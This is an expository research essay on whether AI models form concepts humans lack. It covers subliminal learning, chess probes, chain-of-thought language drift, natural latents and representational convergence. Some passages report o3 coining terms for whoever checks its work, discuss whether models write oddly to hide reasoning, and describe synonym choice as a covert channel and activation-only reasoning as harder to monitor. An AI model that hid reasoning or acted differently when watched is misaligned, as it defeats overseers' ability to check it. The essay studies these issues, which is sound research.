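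Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on a form of finetuning called LoRA, which lets each of the model's tables of weights change in only a few directions. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at an intermediate number of directions and disappeared when they finetuned the whole model. It also depended on the context. One student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13%, not much above the original model's 9%.

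In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced part of this result to Nief and colleagues' use of one training speed throughout. When they tuned the speed for each setting, the most restricted students learned the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student that could change in only one direction per table named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully finetuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full finetuning also transmitted the preference strongly, so the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. But its dependence on context is a reason to doubt that students always learn something they can use anywhere.

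It is puzzling that lists of numbers can carry a preference for an animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They averaged the difference that the instruction makes to the model's activations:

*v* = average of (activation with the instruction − activation with a neutral one).

When they removed *v* from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost no preference for the animal. When they dropped the instruction and added *v* instead, students acquired the preference. Adding *v* makes a model more likely to name the animal and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Students learn a similar direction because it helps them predict the numbers, and they acquire the preference as a side effect. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, *v* had no effect on the model's stated favourite,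 and students did not acquire those preferences.

The preference is a human concept, so the unfamiliar part must be the pattern in the numbers, something like which numbers an owl-loving copy of the model would be slightly more likely to write. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for a simpler description of this pattern. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

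In Pythia, then, much of the signal is a table of frequencies. With a calculator and enough lists, a person could probably use that table to tell a biased teacher from an unbiased one, so this part of the signal is an unnamed concept. Nobody has put the rest into words, and much of it seems specific to particular models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student. When they were models that had started from different random weights and read their training text in a different order, 19% did, usually by about one percentage point.

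People have sometimes missed a signal they could have detected. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests in prose, and the researchers remove every answer that refers to its preference. Feng and colleagues note that people can often identify subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers. Researchers can also look for the trait in the student instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring the trait from a student's weights, which identified the right trait for nearly every student.

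The trait need not have a name. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can learn in the same way to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. No word exists for what such a network calculates. Its printed weights would define the calculation completely, but they would be about as hard to think with as a grue-like category with ten thousand clauses. The experiment shows that one model can pass another a distinction that people would find nearly impossible to use, through data that appears to be about something else. It doesn't show that models develop such distinctions by themselves, because the researchers put this ability into the teacher on purpose.

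It is less clear whether the student has a concept of the signal. The pattern changes the student's behaviour, but this could happen without such a concept, just as the weather can change a person's mood without the person noticing it. To show that the student has the concept, researchers could test whether it can sort new lists by the kind of teacher that wrote them and use the answer in another task.

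### The later layers of a chess network

A network that plays chess well might develop chess concepts of its own. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They looked for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. They trained *probes* at several of the network's 18 layers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a position shows a given concept.

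In the early layers, the best type of probe was right about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is about chance. Accuracy was also lower on Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings don't help. For knight outposts, the accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network moves towards "alien representations" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

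The probes show that human concepts fade in the late layers, but not what replaces them. Those layers might contain strategic ideas that no player has had, or they might contain little strategy of any kind because the network has finished evaluating the position and is preparing its output. Something similar happens in the Gemma model that Sun and colleagues studied, where features for the first letter of the next word become common only at the very end, and these features don't suggest an alien understanding of language.

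The probes may also be missing concepts that are still there. One type of probe used the activations for the whole position, while the others used them at a single point. The first type had more information and could in principle have given no weight to the irrelevant parts, but it was right about knight outposts only 62% of the time, compared with 84% for the best of the others. A probe that does worse with more information was probably trained on too few examples, and the set of ordinary positions contained only 1,500.

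Researchers therefore do not yet have a concept to evaluate here. To find one, they would have to start with the late layers, identify which positions the network represents similarly there, and test whether changing that grouping changes the move it plays. They could then show the groups to strong players and ask what the positions have in common.

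## Is the reasoning that models write drifting away from human language?

Odd words in a model's chain of thought might be an early sign that it has concepts people lack. OpenAI and some other companies hide this text from users or show only summaries of it, but researchers have published excerpts. Some models write very odd things before they give a clear answer. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length: "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another passage, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" over and over, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and returns to its task in readable English. On science questions, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do in ordinary text.

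Researchers call a model's gradual move away from ordinary human usage during training *language drift*. They mostly suspect that reinforcement learning causes it, since scoring the final answer does nothing to keep the written reasoning readable.

### How much of it is unreadable?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models hard science questions and had another model grade how readable their reasoning was. Ten of the 14 were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The reasoning of the six Claude models in this group stayed readable. The other four (DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3) sometimes lapsed into nonsense, usually late in a long chain, and then answered in clear prose. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, almost never lapsed into nonsense.

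Jose then cut QwQ's reasoning at the point where it stopped being readable and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%, so the removed text seems to have helped QwQ. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, and a model would probably do worse without part of its reasoning, whatever that part contained. Jose also collected 100 answers to each question and found almost no correlation (0.061) between how readable the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. If QwQ had found a better way to think than English, its answers should have been right more often when its reasoning was unreadable.

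The results for R1 have not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the test with R1 hosted by a different company. The share of highly unreadable answers fell from about 20% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. The first company had probably set the model up badly. Jose agreed that some of the original paper's claims lacked good evidence, but thought the results for QwQ might be less affected by this problem.

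The evidence from newer models is mixed. People who read GPT-5.1's reasoning found it closer to ordinary prose than o3's, but excerpts from a programming version of GPT-5.1 still contained "marinade" and "illusions". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems, found that 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop. Bilingual people mix languages too, so a Chinese word in an English sentence is poor evidence of a new concept.

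Clear reasoning doesn't show that reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's language. Anthropic has said that it used to train Claude's chains of thought directly, and later versions learned from examples that earlier ones wrote. Nobody outside the company knows how Claude would reason without that training.

### Does better performance require drift?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to prove when drift can happen. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the final answer.) They define the drift of a model *π* as

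LD(*π*) = average over prompts *x* of *D*(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ *π*(· | *x*)),

where *P* is the probability that people would write a given chain of thought and answer, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate *D*, one takes everything people might write, works out ln(*P*/*π*) for each item, and averages the results according to how often people write it. Drift is therefore large when the model gives very low probability to things that people do write.

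Their first theorem is that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift. If we mix any model with more and more of a second one, which writes the least human reasoning possible and then gives the right answer, the drift grows without limit. The reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer. The second theorem is that finetuning on written solutions puts a limit on drift. This training penalises a model for giving low probability to the examples, so the model can't move arbitrarily far from them, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language.

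These two results concern what training permits. In a third, more alarming result, Sullivan and Koller prove that, whatever the cap on drift, a model with a higher cap could earn more reward. They conclude that companies can't keep reasoning readable without harming performance.

The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because their definition counts being right more often than people as drift. Suppose that people get a problem wrong 20% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but gets the problem wrong only 1% of the time. Its drift is

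0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.43.

A model that errs once in a million times has a drift of about 2.26, and one that never errs has infinite drift. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because it gives everything people write at least half its human probability. By this measure, the model that produces gibberish half the time is closer to human language than the one that almost never errs.

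Sullivan and Koller see part of this problem, and reply that if a model wrote the usual human reasoning on a question people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would have changed what the reasoning means. That may be so, but the model could instead write good reasoning in plain English. People seldom write such reasoning only because they seldom get the question right. Better evidence that restricting a model's language can hurt its performance comes from DeepSeek, which found that R1 did slightly worse when rewarded for keeping to one language.

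### When drift appears in practice

A model that sometimes solves a problem can earn more reward by repeating what already works. Sullivan and Koller therefore expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to a model. They trained three small models on school maths problems, partly by reinforcement learning and partly by finetuning on written solutions, with five runs of each. Qwen could already do much of the task, answering about 61% of problems correctly beforehand and 79% after reinforcement learning. Llama went from 8% to 23%, and Gemma from 3% to 12%.

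To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. They then subtracted the score for finetuning from the score for reinforcement learning, so a negative number means reinforcement learning produced text that was harder to follow. The difference was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. The results were similar when they compared versions with about the same accuracy.

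This fits the hypothesis, but the task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model may differ from the others in other ways. The finetuned models had also been trained on tidy human solutions, so some of the difference may come from what they learned about explaining sums, rather than from any effect of reinforcement learning on the models' English.

These small models still wrote in English, though it was sometimes strange. In one problem, Lily makes 50 friends, Amy makes 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they make together. After reinforcement learning, Gemma correctly gave Amy 70 friends. It then wrote that "Lily's total friends" was 50 + 50 = 100, added 20, and got the right answer, 120. Perhaps Gemma made a mistake about Lily and reached the right answer by luck. Or perhaps "Lily's total friends" had come to mean twice Lily's number, in which case the sum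 is correct. This is Davidson's problem of the speaker who calls whales fish. One example can't settle which it was, though many might if Gemma used the phrase the same way each time.

### Four explanations

Odd text in a model's reasoning could be a word with a new meaning, shorthand that saves effort, or a habit that training never removed. It could also be filler, whose meaning doesn't affect the model's answer, though writing it may still help. Researchers could try to tell these apart by changing the odd text and seeing how the model continues.

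| Explanation | Delete the odd text | Put plain English in its place | Put unrelated words in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| New meaning | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds if the translation is right | Accuracy falls |
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, usually with more tokens | Accuracy falls |
| Leftover | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Filler | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

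The results would be less tidy than this, because any edit gives the model text unlike what it is used to, which can itself lower accuracy. Different explanations can also apply to the same habit at different times. 1a3orn suggests that a habit might start by accident, survive because it happens to help, and later acquire a meaning.

There is good evidence that models give words new meanings in their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for many things related to deception and testing.

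None of these is a concept that people lack. "Watchers" is a new word for an old concept. So is "land" in "only owners can land", which Sullivan and Koller cite as typical of Claude's style. It means that only owners can merge changes to a program. "Redwood" covers a looser group of things that English has no single word for, but the last sentence of the previous paragraph describes the group fairly well, so it is at most an unnamed concept.

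Shorthand also expresses concepts that the model already has, and some of it doesn't save tokens. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "dog" to "Dg" while working on a puzzle about animals, although "dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, and the full words would have taken 89. The model was probably copying the way people write notes. It also sometimes mixes up Chinese characters that sound alike, as people do when they type by sound, even though it doesn't type.

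Leftovers are likely because reinforcement learning is bad at assigning credit. When an answer succeeds, training makes everything the model wrote on the way to it slightly more likely, including words that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important match. Researchers at Meta who trained a programming model, quoted in a reader's comment on the essay, found that gibberish usually lowers rewards and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when some answers that contain it succeed. O3's loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" look like leftovers too. They were much rarer before its safety training, so the reinforcement learning that improved its reasoning probably didn't produce most of them.

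Filler could help a model because each extra token gives it another pass through its layers, where it might do useful calculation even if the token is meaningless. GPT-5's reasoning includes long rows of dots, which may or may not serve this purpose. Nonsense might also help a model stop repeating a bad approach, which is how 1a3orn interprets the passage about going insane. Sullivan and Koller tested for filler in their small models by replacing each chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem. The probability of the original answer fell sharply, by 0.59 to 0.69 on average in Llama after reinforcement learning. The words therefore mattered in those models, but nobody has shown the same for o3's loops.

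o3 used "marinade" slightly less in tests of its honesty and safety than on science questions. This counts against some people's suspicion that models write oddly to hide their reasoning from humans, because o3 should then do it most when it has something to hide. A model could also hide a message in readable text. Another commenter on 1a3orn's essay points out that choosing among eight near-synonyms, such as "firm", "robust" or "sound" to describe a plan, could carry three bits of information. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to give them a second, hidden meaning.

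Only the first explanation could involve a new concept. To establish one, researchers would need to find a word that a model uses consistently and relies on for its answers, and that no English phrase can replace without loss. If people could then learn to use the word from examples, the new concept would be one that humans can learn.

Nobody has found such a word in o3's reasoning. When someone asked o3 to work out what a string of its own odd words meant, it tried reading them as acronyms and ciphers, then repeated the whole string 14 times. A word can still be useful to a model that can't explain it. The model that learned Gregor Samsa's preferences in washing machines acted on them well before it could report them.

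Separate training runs also drift in separate directions. When Sullivan and Koller had Llama and Gemma models read the reasoning of other runs of the same model, text from reinforcement learning was again harder for them to follow than text from finetuning. This may mean that the runs did not all arrive at the same better way to think about sums, but they could also have learned the same concept and used different words for it. Researchers would have to compare the runs' activations to find out.

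### Reasoning without words

A model that reasons in text must choose one token at each step. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. The activation behind that choice might be 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, though much of this is probably redundant. Later steps can use earlier activations, but in an ordinary language model the last layer's output can reach the first layer only as a token.

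Some experimental systems remove this restriction by feeding an activation back into the model as its next input, and others let one model send activations directly to another. In an opinion column, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) writes that OpenAI's Astra models pass an intermediate result through the network several times before producing a token. The Russian business news site Инк reports that an OpenAI study attributes the decline in visible reasoning partly to architecture, and also to training methods and cost. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

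A reader can guess what "watchers" means in a chain of thought from the word's ordinary meaning and the sentences around it. Activations have no ordinary meaning, so a reader has to interpret them with probes or sparse autoencoders, which can miss concepts or produce features that come from the tool. Activations also may not divide into separate items to translate, because they can fall anywhere between "firm" and "robust", whereas a model has to choose one of those words when it writes.

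The concepts may still be familiar, since a model can represent Paris in an activation as well as in a word. Readable reasoning was also an incomplete record, as Claude's mistaken account of its own addition shows. But two models that trained together on activations alone could develop signals that human text had never shaped. People could ask one of the models to translate these signals, but they would have trouble telling whether it had done so, as with Davidson's Saturnians.

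## When is translation between two models of the world guaranteed?

People who ask a machine to translate its own signals can't easily check the answer, but it would help to know that a correct translation exists. A few AI researchers have tried to work out when one is guaranteed to exist. An early version of the problem was about goals rather than words.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

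Suppose engineers build an agent that models the world with classical physics and give it the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and the basic description may not mention them. It can no longer determine which states of the world satisfy its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. Engineers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for that.

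De Blanc himself proposes translating states. A function φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several, each with a probability. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the agent can value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)), or at the probability-weighted average of *U* if φ maps *s* to several old states.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict the same observations. A program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

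De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about evenly between the two inner places of the old one. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

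De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't guarantee a good translation, because the program looks for the best map it can find, and there will be a best map even between two models with almost nothing in common.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts are recoverable from another agent's, whatever concepts the other uses. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity. Alice's latent variable may differ from Bob's even though their predictions are identical, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell associate with Quine.

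A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the observations if they are independent once you know it:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Early rolls of a loaded die help you predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the die's bias. If you already know the bias, the early rolls don't improve your predictions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate between observations in this way, since otherwise part of the connection between the observations would remain unexplained.

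A latent variable is *redundant* if you can work it out from either observation alone:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can tell the colour from any patch. A *natural latent* is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. You can estimate it from any fair-sized region, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region tells you almost nothing more about a region some distance away.

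The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To see why this holds in the exact case, let Λ be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable, and fix the value of Λ. The observations are now independent, so anything you calculate from *X*₁ is independent of anything you calculate from *X*₂. But you can calculate *R* from either one, so *R* is independent of itself. This is possible only if *R* has a single value once Λ is fixed, which means that Λ determines *R*.

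If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent variable mediates, so it determines Alice's. If Bob's is also natural, each variable determines the other, so they contain the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, which mediates trivially because once you know *X*₁, learning *X*₂ adds nothing to what you know about *X*₁. So if Alice's variable is to be recoverable from any latent variable Bob might use, it must be recoverable from *X*₁. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so Alice's variable must also be recoverable from *X*₂, which makes it redundant.

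This half of the result is less restrictive than it sounds, because Alice's guarantee has to cover even a Bob who uses *X*₁ to explain its own connection with *X*₂. Such a Bob has memorised one observation and explained very little. Most thinkers Alice meets will have better explanations, and her concept may translate into all of theirs even if it isn't natural.

### Two postcards

Suppose two people on holiday in the same town write home on the same day. Each postcard mentions whether it is raining, and each has a red or a blue stamp. Rain is as likely as not, and the senders pick their stamps at random. Let *S* be the weather, and let *A* and *B* be the stamp colours:

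*X*₁ = (*S*, *A*) and *X*₂ = (*S*, *B*).

The cards always agree about the weather, and Alice explains this by the weather itself, *S*. *S* mediates between the cards because, once you know the weather, only the stamps are uncertain, and they are independent. *S* is also redundant, because you can read it off either card. So *S* is a natural latent, and any other explanation of the agreement must contain it.

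Bob uses (*S*, *A*), the weather together with the colour of the stamp on card 1. This explains the agreement too, with an unnecessary detail. To translate from his variable to Alice's, you ignore the stamp. In the other direction there is a gap:

*H*(*S*, *A* | *S*) = *H*(*A*) = 1 bit,

where *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average amount of information about *Y* that you still lack when you know *X*. The weather gives no hint of the stamp's colour, so someone who has only Alice's variable is one bit short of Bob's.

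Alice could still learn what Bob means by looking at card 1, because the colour is missing only from her explanation of why the cards agree. So a concept can be easy to grasp even though the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Bob could also store the same two bits as the stamp's colour and whether card 1 is "matched". A matched card either reports rain and has a red stamp, or reports dry weather and has a blue one. Neither fact alone gives any information about the weather, but together they determine it. "Matched" is defined much like "grue". A researcher who examined Bob's concepts one at a time would find none for rain, although the theorem guarantees that Bob has the information.

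### Where the guarantee runs out

Few real variables are exactly natural, but the theorem also holds approximately. If Λ mediates exactly, and each observation leaves at most ε bits of doubt about *R*, then Λ leaves at most 2ε bits of doubt about *R*. In the example of the two groups of writers who learned from different schoolbooks, suppose each half of a document contains five different words that the groups continue differently, and that a writer follows her group's habit 90% of the time. Each half then leaves about 0.04 bits of doubt about her group, so any model that fully explains the connection between the halves must leave at most about 0.09 bits of doubt about it.

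That nearly guarantees translation between two language models that both predict these words well, but not between a model and people who have never noticed the habits, because those people don't make the same predictions. The theorem assumes agreement, much as Davidson's interpreters do. If Alice and Bob agree about only some parts of the world, the guarantee covers only those parts. But machine concepts are most interesting where a machine predicts something that people can't. For example, the theorem did not apply to the ophthalmologists before their lesson, but the lesson still worked.

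The two models must also divide the world in the same way. If someone divides the postcards' contents into weather and stamps, the two parts have no connection to explain. The weather is then no longer a natural latent, because it can't be inferred from the stamps.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. If the holidaymakers occasionally misreport the weather, nothing that varies is certain to match on both cards. An exactly redundant variable would therefore have to be constant, and a constant can't explain why the cards usually agree.

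Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that some function maps Bob's variable to Alice's. That translation might take too long to compute, as the factors of a large number can, or it might have ten thousand clauses. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

They still expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents. A system with little room for information should tend to keep the smallest variable that still explains the connection, and one that can't rely on any single input should look for what many inputs have in common. A natural latent fits both descriptions. This is an informal argument about what is likely, which researchers can test by comparing networks.

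### Do networks end up alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, images and text are like those shadows because both are partial records of the same world.

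Huh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of them belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.01 is chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a great deal left to explain.

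They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations will serve for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that in an idealised world, networks with a certain kind of training would measure the similarity of two things *a* and *b* by

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

apart from a constant. This is large when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Pictures and words would give the same answer, provided every event had exactly one picture and one description. Real pictures and descriptions leave things out. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech, or whether words can describe what it is like to watch a total eclipse.

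If two networks arrange texts in the same shape, we should be able to line up the shapes without matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage. They trained a translator on embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another, so the training data never included the same passage from both models. They trained it to produce embeddings that were hard to tell apart from the second model's real ones, to return roughly the original embedding after translating there and back, and to preserve the distances between passages.

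On new passages of the same type, the right embedding was the closest of the 8,192 embeddings to the translator's output between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. On medical records, this rate ranged from 1% to 100%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, it never exceeded 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

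This result is impressive because the translator had only the arrangement of the points, while even Davidson's interpreters can see what a speaker is looking at. But the passages on both sides came from the same collection of English questions and answers. The translator could also pick out the right passage without a complete translation. If one model represented a rare distinction and the translator lost it, the score would hardly change.

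### How much do they share?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) criticises the measurements behind the hypothesis, because larger networks can score as more alike by chance. They represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, which gives researchers more pairs from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to measure the score chance would produce, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities in one model with all those in another, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together,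 but not on the overall arrangement.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think the agreement extends further. They joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models shared more of the links but agreed much less on their lengths. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the one for neighbours. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend when applied to the best match over many layers, although the trend kept its direction at a fixed layer. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

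The criticism most relevant to new concepts is that models may agree on broad categories but differ on detail. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead.

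Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the test becoming finer, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes finer, but think fine agreement is what it should measure. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so fine agreement is possible. Longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models only up to about 100 to 250 words. Language and vision models seem to share the category of cars, but differ in which cars they represent as most similar. A concept that an AI has and humans lack could easily be a fine distinction of this sort, so agreement on broad categories is little reason to expect that humans share all of an AI's concepts.

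High similarity scores can also have causes other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained models scored 0.612. The trained models were much more alike in the layers that take in a problem (0.875) than in those that produce an answer (0.274). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection that apparent agreement may be a spurious correlation unless something fixes what a representation is about.

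An experiment that changes a model's behaviour is less open to that objection. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for thousands of English words, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce each word. They then looked for a single rotation that mapped one model's directions onto another's, and tested it on words they had not used to find it. In one test, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures, and added it to half of an image showing two dogs. The model then reported an elephant in that half. Across 24 pairs of objects, such changes worked 92% of the time.

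The image model had also been trained on text. With image classifiers trained without any text, the rotated directions had only 20% to 23% as much effect as the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of that effect also applied to related categories, so much of the agreement was again about broad kinds.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on what networks are converging towards. Nearly all the evidence is also based on things people have already described. Murphy and Brostow matched English words, and Huh and colleagues matched captions. Such tests can measure how well networks agree on human concepts, but they would hardly detect a concept with no word or caption.

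### From agreement between machines to agreement with people

If networks grow alike because they all model the same world, we might expect people to share their concepts too. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks' representations resemble brain activity and that networks' measures of visual similarity somewhat match people's judgments. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the argument by treating brain activity as another view of the same reality, so whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains.

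But networks have other things in common. They learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take, so they may agree partly because they learned the same human categories. They also often share an architecture that people don't have. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

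So agreement between machines doesn't establish agreement with people. Two networks trained on retinal images could agree about every patient while ophthalmologists could only guess. Two machines that both explained the postcards with (*S*, *A*) could translate each other's explanations perfectly, and Alice's explanation would still be missing one bit. Direct comparisons with human judgements are better evidence, and they showed a weaker match for anything related to the senses or the body.

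Agreement between machines may be more useful for finding concepts that people lack. A distinction that appears in several networks, despite their having different training data and architectures, is less likely to be an accident of one network's training and more likely to reflect something in the world. People would therefore have more reason to try to learn it.

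## How can a translation of a model's internal states be checked?

If several networks share a distinction that people lack, people have a reason to translate it, but they need a way to tell a good translation from a bad one. Quine doubted that this is always possible, even between human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit".

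To test this guess, the linguist says "Gavagai?" in different situations and finds that people agree when a rabbit is present and disagree when none is. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. People would agree in the same situations if "gavagai" meant one of those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

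The linguist could try to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai" by pointing to the ears and then to a foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she has to ask in the local language, so she must first decide which local expression means "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", and then "yes" would be the right answer even if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict.

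Quine's thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that no fact makes one translation manual the right one, even if we count every physical fact about the speakers. The problem is therefore more than a lack of evidence. He thought the same was true within a single language, since you could in principle interpret your neighbour's word "rabbit" to mean rabbit parts.

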